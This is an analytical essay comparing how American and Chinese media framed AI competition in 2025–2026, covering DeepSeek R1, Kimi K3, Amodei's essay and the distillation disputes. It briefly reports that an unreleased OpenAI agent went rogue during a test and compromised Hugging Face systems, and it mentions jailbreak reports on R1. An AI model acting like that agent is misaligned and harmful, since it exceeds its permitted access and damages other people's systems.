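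Van Noort interpreted the videos rather than counting their features, so her results don't show how many contained each emotion. YouTube's search ranking also determined which videos she saw. Because Chinese censors block YouTube, the videos are evidence of what CGTN told foreigners. They are still a useful baseline. They portray America as a nervous front-runner, and Chinese writers were still describing American nervousness in 2026, calling it "anxiety" in May and something close to "panic" in August. Van Noort also noticed that the videos were inconsistent about whether China was catching up, already equal or in the lead, and that inconsistency has lasted too.

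### The threat of sanctions in July 2026

In late July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), published on July 27, reported the Chinese commerce ministry's response. A spokesperson called the American approach a typical example of "AI hegemony", said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and warned that China would take all necessary measures if Washington acted.

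The spokesperson's defense was that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, and that some led the world in certain fields. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The spokesperson ended by asking for more dialogue on AI.

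China Daily's short article tells the complete blockade story, in which America abuses its power, Chinese companies succeed anyway through research and self-reliance, and China still wants to talk. Nearly all of it comes from the ministry. China Daily did not test the claim about release dates or explain what evidence the American officials said they had. The release dates are weak evidence anyway, because a company could distill an earlier American model and still release its own on the same day as the next American one.

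In April, Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) had carried similar wording from the Foreign Ministry, which called an earlier American accusation about AI labs' intellectual property "utterly groundless". In September, Global Times quoted the commerce ministry again, in almost the same terms as in July. Someone who coded all three articles would record three outlets rejecting the accusation, although the statements came from only two ministries.

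### Amodei's essay in Global Times

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. He also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation by Chinese labs. The essay led to a dispute, which the Associated Press reported under a headline about Beijing hitting back.

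The English edition of Global Times responded within two days with a long news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's hope that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". The Chinese coverage accurately reports that Amodei wanted to hold China back, as he wrote so himself, but Global Times disagrees with him about the reason, which it says is commercial.

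Global Times cited two Chinese experts on Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's business from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political weight and a higher valuation if it persuades people that its technology will decide the fate of nations, because they then see it as strategic infrastructure rather than an ordinary software firm. Either explanation could be true, but a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Liu himself warned that people should take long-term risks seriously.

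As the Chinese-language commentary in Beijing Daily explained, Amodei feared that China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States, so he proposed to widen the gap first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterward. Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecom commentator, thought that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down, but the two aims are consistent in that order. A better objection is that Beijing would have little reason to negotiate with a country that had just spent years trying to hold it back. The commentary made roughly this point when it called the plan a delusion.

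The English report relied heavily on Western critics. Citing the BBC, it quoted an American investor who said Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic. It also said The Atlantic had "raised similar questions", but the lines it quoted were the magazine's descriptions of skeptics' views. Under the subheading "Not a zero-sum game", it approvingly cited the head of the American company Hugging Face, who had said China was winning the AI race with open models.

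### Foreign readers and readers at home

State media seem to change little of their central argument for foreigners, judging by Chinese and English texts on the same essay. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted a Global Times editorial whose sentences closely match the Chinese commentary, including the phrase "silent AI Cold War" and the warning that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Reuters may have done its own translation from the Chinese, so the match does not prove that foreigners received the same editorial, but the English news report made many of the same accusations.

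The Chinese commentary and the English report try to persuade in different ways. The commentary cites no experts and no Western newspapers. It opens by comparing Amodei's proposal to *fan neijuan*, "against involution", a familiar slogan in China for ending ruinous competition between companies. The English report cites named experts, quotes the BBC and The Atlantic, and includes a passage on China's contribution to AI governance. Genre explains some of this, since commentaries everywhere cite fewer people than news reports do. But quoting Western skeptics also makes sense when readers may distrust a Chinese state newspaper.

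Hu's Chinese columns are much harsher than the English report. He called American AI a deformed child and a lame duck, and wrote that Amodei had dark things in his heart. He also took runaway AI seriously, but as an American defect, arguing that a brain with no body and nothing to do gets bored and makes trouble. He was partly arguing with other Chinese people, and his second column begins with those in technology circles who agreed with Amodei about the risks. Hu said he respected them and believed Amodei really wanted to reduce the danger, but warned them not to overlook Amodei's hostility to China. The English report doesn't mention these sympathizers, whom Hu wanted to win back.

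In their study of the 2023 summit, Zhang and Shaw found that People's Daily took a gentler tone with its domestic readers than China Daily did with foreign readers. The September texts don't repeat that pattern, and Hu's are harsher than the English report. The comparison is rough because it involves different outlets and a columnist speaking for himself, but it suggests that state media aren't always soft at home and combative abroad.

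The friendliest material for foreign readers was about China rather than America. During the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Global Times distributed *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) through PR Newswire, a press-release service that also appeared in CSET's American data. An Australian news agency's website carried the text. Researchers who counted such copies as Australian coverage would be misclassifying Chinese publicity.

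### Anthropic's changing role

Chinese state media do not always portray American labs negatively. In 2026, their coverage of Anthropic depended largely on whether the company was opposing the US government or encouraging it.

In April, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Wang Jiahao's *AI Crossroads* (2026), published in Beijing Review, an English-language state magazine, said that many saw the case as political power overriding technological ethics. *Anthropic Case Shows Two Contrary Visions for Governing AI* (Liang and Zhang, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, similarly presented the company's refusal as an ethical position.

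On May 14 Anthropic published a policy paper advising Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Two weeks later the same newspaper ran *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). Liang Yilian cowrote both newspaper articles. The blockade story could present Anthropic as either a victim of American power or a servant of it. Portraying the company both ways isn't dishonest, since it can act well in one dispute and badly in another.

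In June, Chinese coverage briefly portrayed Anthropic as closer to a victim again. The US government had demanded that the company cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. The China Daily opinion article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu, 2026) blamed Washington and compared the demand to Cold War tactics.

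By late August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, was attacking Anthropic. Even so, its article began with Amodei's vision of AI curing most diseases and ending poverty, and credited his company with "astonishing technical capabilities". This praise also helps the attack, because a weak company would not be much of a threat, but ordinary Chinese readers still learn that an American lab is very good at what it does.

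### Commercial outlets and technology reporters

The same day Global Times described a Cold War script, Chinese commercial media mostly told readers that AI had become dangerous. On September 13, Huxiu, a business and technology site, ran at least three articles about Amodei's essay.

The earliest report came from Cailianshe, a financial news service that belongs to a state-owned newspaper group in Shanghai. *马斯克、奥尔特曼、阿莫代伊：应放缓模型迭代* (Cailianshe, 2026) ("Musk, Altman, Amodei: Model Releases Should Slow Down") has a four-point summary that covers the proposed slowdown, support from rival executives, the danger of attacks by AI agents, and the obstacles in antitrust law and the White House, but not the curbs on China. A technology account's article on Huxiu, *一年后agent可能组建僵尸网络，四巨头齐呼刹车* (2026) ("In a Year Agents Could Build Botnets: Four Giants Call for the Brakes"), did include chip export limits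 in its summary, in a single clause at the end of Amodei's three-step plan.

Huxiu's own reporter, Huang Tianyuan (2026), gave China more attention in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车* ("Altman and Musk Hit the Brakes on AI Together"). She began with a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, then listed nine points from Amodei's essay and recent interviews with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The last point was about China. She distinguished between the two men's positions, whereas Global Times portrayed the American effort as united. Amodei wanted a wider American lead to make a slowdown possible, while Altman emphasized shared safety rules between the countries.

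Both Huang and the technology account pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for a slowdown. Global Times described a similar commercial motive but added a charge of hegemony. These reporters still respected the American labs. They closely followed technical claims, such as AI helping to develop its own successors, and they treated an American executive's fears as news about AI rather than news about America.

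Chinese technology writers can be hard on Chinese companies too. They use the dismissive term *taoke* (套壳, "putting on a shell") for repackaging someone else's model as one's own. In November 2023 critics applied it to 01.AI, a Beijing startup whose model closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. The company replied that it had trained the model from scratch. Such criticism undermines the simple story of self-reliance, but it is about one company's honesty and doesn't challenge the larger claim about national progress.

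Chinese technologists can also be harsher about America than the state press. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the American newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) describes a personal blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu compared Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and said he had joined DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI away. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai all covered the post sympathetically. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, and argues that Chinese technologists used to think they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts but are now furious to find that some of those Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

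If she is right, people who know American AI well have come to believe part of the blockade story on their own, and it doesn't come only from officials. Her evidence is one viral post, the reaction to it and her own conversations, so it can't show how many Chinese engineers feel this way. Hu's complaint about Amodei's admirers, written the day after Liu's post, suggests that opinion was still divided.

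### What censorship hides

Chinese editors risk losing the article or their jobs if they misjudge what propaganda officials will accept, so they cut a lot before anyone asks them to. Liu did this publicly when he broke off a passage on whether AI might lead to communism and explained that he was worried about getting past the censors.

A published article is therefore good evidence of what an outlet could safely print, but not of what its writer thinks. Liang Yilian may have changed her mind about Anthropic between April and May because of its policy paper, an editor may have ordered the second article, or both articles may reflect official guidance. Readers can't tell which from the articles alone. Cailianshe's editors may have left the China curbs out of their summary because investors cared more about the slowdown, or because they wanted to avoid a diplomatic subject until officials had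 spoken.

Differences between outlets are more informative than any one outlet's tone. Beijing Daily reposted the Global Times commentary at 5:36 p.m. on September 13. Huang's article, which appeared on Huxiu at 9:39 that evening, began with human extinction and left China until the end. Any guidance editors had received by then did not force every outlet to treat the essay as an attack on China.

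Readers' comments need similar care. Zhang describes the response to Liu's post as overwhelmingly supportive, including in the comments below it, but authors on WeChat can choose which comments other readers see. Support on other platforms is somewhat better evidence, although moderators there delete posts too. A Chinese engineer who trusted Anthropic more than DeepSeek would also have had good reasons to keep quiet that week.

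## The DeepSeek release as told in each country

Reporters in both countries covered DeepSeek's R1 within the same few weeks, which makes it the best single case for comparing their coverage. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone could download and run it. The company put the cost of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, very little by American standards.

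### From release to "Sputnik moment"

The American panic came about a week after the release.

- **January 20, 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1. The same day, Chinese state media show its founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang.
- **January 26:** Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, posts that R1 is "AI's Sputnik moment".
- **January 27:** DeepSeek's app is now the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to the Wikipedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and the company loses a record $593 billion in market value.
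- **January 29:** The Guardian, a British newspaper, reports that OpenAI is reviewing allegations that DeepSeek used its models to build its own.

R1 was the same model on January 27 as on January 20, but by then it had become popular and investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. This gave reporters outside the technology press an obvious story. Much of the coverage viewed R1 in geopolitical terms, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Reporters could have covered the market crash without making it a story about China, because the same savings at an American lab could also have frightened investors.

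Andreessen's phrase refers to the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, which many Americans took as proof that their country was falling behind. The comparison was already common enough for CSET to include in its keyword search, but it now spread quickly. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The New Yorker ran the headline "Is DeepSeek China's Sputnik Moment?"

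The Sputnik analogy casts the United States as having just discovered that it is losing, and it implies that the government should respond. It fits badly in other ways, because the Soviet satellite came from a secret state program and flew on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek was a private company that gave its model away, including to Americans. Some academics objected early. On February 7, *DeepSeek's AI* (Petersen, 2025), an article from Monash University in Australia, urged readers to examine both the claims about the breakthrough and the language journalists used for it.

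Early Chinese coverage sounded calmer. An English-language report from Xinhua, the state news agency, described the "just-released" R1 as an important technological breakthrough and said the model had developed its reasoning abilities through deep learning alone. It also quoted Andreessen, the investor who had supplied the American slogan of alarm, calling R1 one of the most amazing breakthroughs he had ever seen. More than a dozen technology hashtags were trending that week on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform.

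State media later became more triumphant. On February 14, Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" (*heng kong chu shi*) that had put China in the lead and left the United States following. The contrast with Schumer's speech is partly due to timing, because he spoke during the initial shock, while Xinhua had had more than two weeks to see how the world reacted.

### One Nvidia chip, four readings

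*AI is Discursive, AI is Material*, by Liu and Widder, is the most detailed comparison of how people in the two countries talked about DeepSeek. It covers the months after the release and draws on US government documents, articles on Xinhua's website Xinhuanet, posts on the American discussion site Reddit, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Liu and Widder identified the dominant framing in each source and followed three themes across all four. Each theme links a physical thing to a political story: chips to national sovereignty, data centers to scale, and model weights to openness.

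The clearest results come from coverage of the chip. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a processor that Nvidia built with reduced specifications to sell in China under the export controls.

| Body of text | Main reading of the chip |
|---|---|
| US government documents | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's stock price |
| Zhihu | China is still bound to CUDA |

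The American documents treated R1 as evidence that the controls had loopholes. A report from a House committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet articles drew the opposite conclusion. One from March 2025 described the restrictions as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and argued that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold back Chinese AI.

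Ordinary users had other concerns. Reddit users connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. This undercuts the official Chinese account, because a company that relies on American software has not escaped American technology. These labels describe only the main reading of the chip in each place, and Reddit users, for example, also argued about DeepSeek's censorship, its handling of personal data and how well it worked.

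Like Zhihu's engineers, ordinary Weibo users departed from the official line. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Bei Zhang, 2025) examined 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, the month of R1's release. Institutions promoted messages about compliance, while ordinary users were more emotional and often satirical. Neither study represents the Chinese public as a whole, since people who post about AI are more interested in it than most, and censors remove some of what they write.

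Liu and Widder's larger idea is a loop they call "discursive-material articulation". People claim there is an AI race. Governments and companies use the claim to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race.

American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, the H800. When DeepSeek did well with it, officials took that success as a reason for more controls. Data centers can create a similar cycle, in which people fund them because they believe better AI needs ever more computing power, and the new data centers then seem to confirm that belief. R1 could have challenged the belief, because it performed well with a small fraction of the computing power people assumed its American rivals needed. But neither government gave up on scale, and American officials argued for building faster.

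Later evidence fits the idea. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models, citing the expensive program to remove Huawei equipment from American networks, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A defense bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Reporters can now cite that order as a sign of how serious the contest has become.

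A self-reinforcing claim can still be true. Chips may really have leaked through Singapore, and R1 really was close to the best American models. Liu and Widder go further and write that the race is not a fact that commentary describes. They are right if "race" means a contest that must end with one winner, because nobody has shown that AI development must end that way. Their claim is less convincing if the word only means that Chinese and American labs are trying to outdo each other, which they plainly are. Comparing texts also cannot show how much the rhetoric affected policy. The US government had been tightening chip controls since 2022 and might have continued even if nobody had compared R1 to Sputnik.

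A weakness of both official accounts is that they could fit either outcome, so neither side had to reconsider its view of the other. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have said that the export controls were working, and Xinhuanet could have said that they were unjustly harming China. When DeepSeek succeeded, American officials wanted tighter controls, and Xinhuanet called the controls futile.

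The study's official American texts are government documents, while its official Chinese texts are Xinhua articles, so it does not compare American news with Chinese news. The "chokepoint that leaks" is therefore how officials in Washington saw the chip. American reporters often quoted those officials, but they also quoted investors, engineers and critics of the controls, and the study did not measure how often they quoted each group.

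### Positive and negative sentences

A smaller academic study compared 27 English-language news articles about DeepSeek, 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. Software classified sentences as positive, neutral or negative, producing 1,039 codes.

| Tone | Chinese outlets (490 codes) | Western outlets (549 codes) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 (18%) | 43 (8%) |
| Neutral | 317 (65%) | 360 (66%) |
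| Negative | 83 (17%) | 146 (27%) |

The difference is statistically significant but small (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.18). Even the significance is doubtful, because the test treats all 1,039 sentences as independent, when they come from only 27 articles and sentences in the same article tend to share a tone. The Western group includes the BBC, so the sample is not purely American. The Chinese articles were all in English, so many were probably written for foreign readers.

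Sentiment also differs from framing because it measures only whether the words in a sentence are pleasant or unpleasant. "China has caught up with Silicon Valley" could count as positive, neutral or negative, but it always uses the race frame. A sentence about Nvidia's shares plunging is negative but need not be about China.

Sentiment figures can be misleading about how the press portrayed DeepSeek. Much of the negative sentiment in the Chinese articles was about American restrictions, and the same articles often presented DeepSeek as the answer to them, so it would be wrong to read the 17% as criticism of DeepSeek. The discussion of positive Western coverage also includes a warning that DeepSeek's storage of user data in China could hinder its adoption in the United States, which fits the threat frame far better than it fits praise.

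The study supports the modest conclusion that these articles contained mostly plain information. About two-thirds of the codes on each side were neutral, and the two groups differed mainly in the remaining third.

### What the coverage left out

In March 2025, CJR interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers the Chinese technology industry for Rest of World, a news site that reports mainly on technology outside the West. She criticized a stereotype, very common in mainstream coverage, that every Chinese business and even every Chinese individual acts to compete with America. After R1 came out, she had watched DeepSeek's researchers discuss technical problems with American researchers on X, and they seemed proud of a scientific result and eager to share it. She did not rule out some nationalism, but thought business, branding and reputation mattered more.

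Zhou's observation doesn't establish what motivates DeepSeek's staff, because researchers who use X, which China blocks, may be friendlier to foreigners than their colleagues are. But it does show that reporters who looked could have found a different story.

Her explanation for why so few told it is persuasive. Foreign reporters struggle to get visas, and Chinese citizens usually cannot work as foreign correspondents inside China, so much of the reporting happens from abroad. Chinese executives avoid attention, and they especially fear that English-language outlets will turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China. Their silence makes that story more likely, because it leaves American investors and politicians, who are easy to reach, to explain what a Chinese model means.

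Zhou also qualified the claim that R1 had made advanced chips unnecessary, noting that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips early and built on Silicon Valley research that had used a great many chips. But she agreed with the state-run Xinhuanet that American restrictions were pushing Chinese companies toward methods that need less American hardware.

DeepSeek itself said that its widely quoted cost figure covered only the final training run, according to a Hoover Institution paper on the company's researchers. The paper also includes an estimate closer to half a billion dollars. The smaller figure made the Chinese achievement more impressive and heightened American alarm. Xinhua's early report contrasted R1's cost with the "hundreds of millions, if not billions" that American companies typically invest.

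Journalists noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and other subjects sensitive in China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) called the evidence in media reports largely anecdotal and tested R1 with 100 questions in 10 categories. R1's answers differed from those of a mostly Western group of models in every category, so the reporters were right about the version they had used. But the version of R1 that Amazon hosted on its cloud service did not show the same difference. Whether an American encountered the censorship could therefore depend on who was running the model, which a few screenshots from DeepSeek's app could not show.

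Apart from concerns about censorship and data privacy, the model itself posed risks. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites reports on R1's weaknesses that two American security companies, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks, published in January 2025. The Palo Alto Networks report was about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Jailbreaks mattered more than usual with R1 because a company can fix a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

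The negative themes in the 13 Western articles included security, market disruption, geopolitics and censorship. The Chinese articles dealt with technical obstacles and ethics. The study's summary of the themes doesn't include loss of human control or help with making weapons, but individual articles may have mentioned them, since the software only sorted sentences by tone.

DeepSeek and other large Chinese AI companies had already signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press. The group warns against reading the pledge as proof that Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company can promise *anquan* while thinking mainly of hackers or forbidden content. Even so, reporters could have cited the pledge and asked DeepSeek what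 it had done to make R1 safe.

Some American coverage did discuss both the AI race and its risks. A story from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation repeated Andreessen's Sputnik comparison and then quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about the dangers of AI. He said the competition came with risks and "isn't just about who launches the best chatbot". The story presented the race first and the danger as a consequence of it.

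### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The excitement about DeepSeek did not last, at least on social media. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracks posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak of the five when R1 came out, then fell to a low, flat level and never had a comparable revival. The study does not cover Kimi, the model family that caused the next big shock.

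Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest model whose weights a company had promised to publish. It ranked first on a leaderboard for coding web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though Moonshot acknowledged that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were still better overall. American journalists and officials immediately used the same language as before. Gizmodo's headline, *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026), presented the release as a country's attack on an industry.

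David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said, "This is how you lose the AI race", as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). He blamed American regulation. Constantin (2026) reported this alongside two other American reactions in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, an article for the European technology site The Next Web. Each of the three men used the race story to make a different complaint about America. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending about a trillion dollars when China spent less.

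The South China Morning Post's coverage of Kimi K3 moved from surprise to restrictions in just over a week. On July 20, Xinmei Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". The next day, Howard Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, asked what the model meant for America's vast spending on computing. On July 28, Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported on a debate over whether to ban Chinese open models.

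Chinese outlets quickly reported the American reaction as good news. On July 17, a Guancha.cn headline said American media were marveling at a lead that shrank by the month. Three days later, Phoenix, a large commercial news site, published *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026) ("China's Open Model Kimi K3 Crashes US Chip Stocks"). According to the article, the bank JPMorgan called the release day a "DeepSeek 2.0 moment".

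The body of Phoenix's article was more careful than the headline, describing K3 as the last straw for chip stocks. A commentary on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *月之暗面带来“第三次冲击”* ("Moonshot Brings a 'Third Shock'"), was more careful still, noting that chip stocks were already falling before the release and that investors were also worried about rising oil prices and disappointing company results. It also reported that shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 28% and 16% in Hong Kong on July 17, although both companies had other troubles. If K3 contributed to those losses, it hurt Chinese companies as well as American ones, which doesn't fit easily with a story about one country beating another.

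In *月之暗面回应K3* ("Moonshot Responds on K3"), Luo (2026) interviewed Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, for the Beijing News. Elon Musk had suggested that his next model might surpass Kimi. Huang said he hoped that Musk's company would come and arm-wrestle with Moonshot, and that the two could make progress together. Zhou had noticed a similar attitude among DeepSeek's researchers, who were competitive but did not seem to regard American engineers as enemies.

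The argument about chips also returned. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by training K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some of them in Thailand. *Kimi K3太强惹麻烦！美国指控月之暗面违规用GB300芯片训练* (2026) ("Kimi K3 Is So Strong It Causes Trouble"), published by the Chinese site Kuai Keji, called the accusation groundless and attributed it to K3's dazzling performance. It offered no more evidence for that verdict than for the accusation, and reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded. Liu and Widder had found essentially the same split in 2025, with the chip treated as a leak in Washington and as a grievance in China.

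Safety came up more often in the coverage this time, partly because of an incident involving OpenAI. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, recalled that an unreleased OpenAI agent had gone rogue during a test the previous week and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, in its defense against the attack. The commentary argued that banning Chinese models would not remove the security threat, since everyone else could still use them, and that a ban would undo "delicate and necessary" progress in talks with Beijing on AI safety.

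Censorship also remained a subject. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), published on July 29 by the American news site Semafor, reported that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model that researchers had derived from it said the evidence existed. By October 1, an American-published column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), had raised the possibility that a Chinese system might escape control, a danger largely absent from the Sputnik headlines of January 2025.

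## How far the two portrayals match

The few researchers who have compared American and Chinese coverage of AI have mostly used Chinese outlets that publish in English, so their results are a better guide to what foreigners read than to what people in mainland China read. The 2026 dispute over distillation allows a closer comparison, because outlets in both countries covered the same events within hours of each other, and many of the texts from China are in Chinese.

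### The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post

In *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analyzed 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post to see how the two newspapers portrayed the contest between China and the United States for leadership in AI. They worked partly by hand and partly with software that combined dictionaries, which are lists of words that signal a frame, with named entity recognition, which identifies the names of people, organizations and places. This combination can help separate a story about conflict between countries from one about two American companies suing each other, which a plain keyword search would often confuse.

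The two papers described what AI could do and how many uses it had in similar ways, but their coverage of risks and conflicts clearly differed. The Washington Post appeared more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

Nguyen and Hekman found that the newspapers disagreed about AI itself. If their portrayals mirrored each other, each would describe the rival country in the same hostile terms. But a Washington Post reporter who exposes biased hiring software in Ohio, for example, is criticizing AI without criticizing China.

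The study attributes the gap to culture, but it compares only one newspaper from each side, so it can't separate national culture from newsroom habits. Ownership might matter too, since Alibaba, which owns the Hong Kong newspaper, sells AI. But ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the Washington Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which also sells AI. The results also predate ChatGPT and the October 2022 export controls, and they don't represent the mainland Chinese press.

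### AlphaGo in 2016

An older study that does include the mainland press compared American and Chinese coverage of AlphaGo, the program from Google-owned DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. The match made the front page of the New York Times, and people in China, where the board game originated, followed it intensely. The three researchers used both counts and close reading, and found that the Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. They attributed this to cultural differences, including how each country understands Go.

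The explanation is plausible, since few Americans play Go and many would have seen AlphaGo simply as a machine that had beaten a human. But other explanations fit just as well. The loser was Korean, not Chinese. China's national AI plan was still 16 months away, and Chinese editors had less reason to see an American company's success as a setback for their own country.

The AlphaGo study, like Nguyen and Hekman's, found more worry about AI itself in American coverage than in Chinese coverage. It also shows that Chinese journalists could report calmly on an American-owned lab's victory, at least before AI became a national priority.

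### American pessimism in general

American journalists may simply be gloomier about most subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 12,924 English-language articles about AI published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It uses language models to extract each article's moral, or implied lesson. The moral of a story about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might be that people should not trust machines with their health.

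North American stories had more morals of caution and fewer about innovation and collaboration. However, Piper and Pearman found that this pattern was largely due to a general negativity in North American news rather than any special concern about AI.

A separate sentiment analysis supports the same conclusion. It covered news from 12 countries, including the United States but not China, between May 2023 and May 2024. Software classified roughly 60% to 75% of AI articles as negative, and the proportions were nearly the same for articles that also mentioned China. Finding many negative American stories about Chinese AI is therefore not enough to show hostility to China, because American stories about American AI may be just as negative.

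Summaries of this research can make the contrast look sharper than it is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes risk as almost entirely absent from the Chinese state media that van Noort examined. But the CGTN videos in her sample did discuss job losses and privacy.

Two recent studies of DeepSeek coverage use mainland Chinese-language reporting, but neither compares it with American news. Liu and Widder compare Xinhua's articles with US government documents. Lupano's *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* compares the Chinese website of People's Daily with its Italian-language edition. This comparison can reveal differences between what the party tells Chinese and Italian readers.

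### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, is legal and common. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' output to build competing models. Early in 2026, both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, and the White House made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

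In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, and China's commerce ministry answered that American companies distill too. *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026), a story in The Straits Times from the news agency AFP, led with the Chinese accusation and gave the American one as background.

The best material for a comparison comes from September 8 and 9. Three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. The title on the NSA website attributes "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies". Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), referred to China instead of the companies and to stealing instead of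 distillation. The article's first sentence used the milder word "glean" but still named China as the culprit.

The Associated Press was more careful. Its story, which ABC News ran as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), described the accused as Chinese AI developers, quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson at some length and reported that four of the companies had not immediately responded. It left out the Chinese claim that American companies distill too. The commerce ministry had first made that claim in July, though it did not repeat it until some hours after the AP story appeared.

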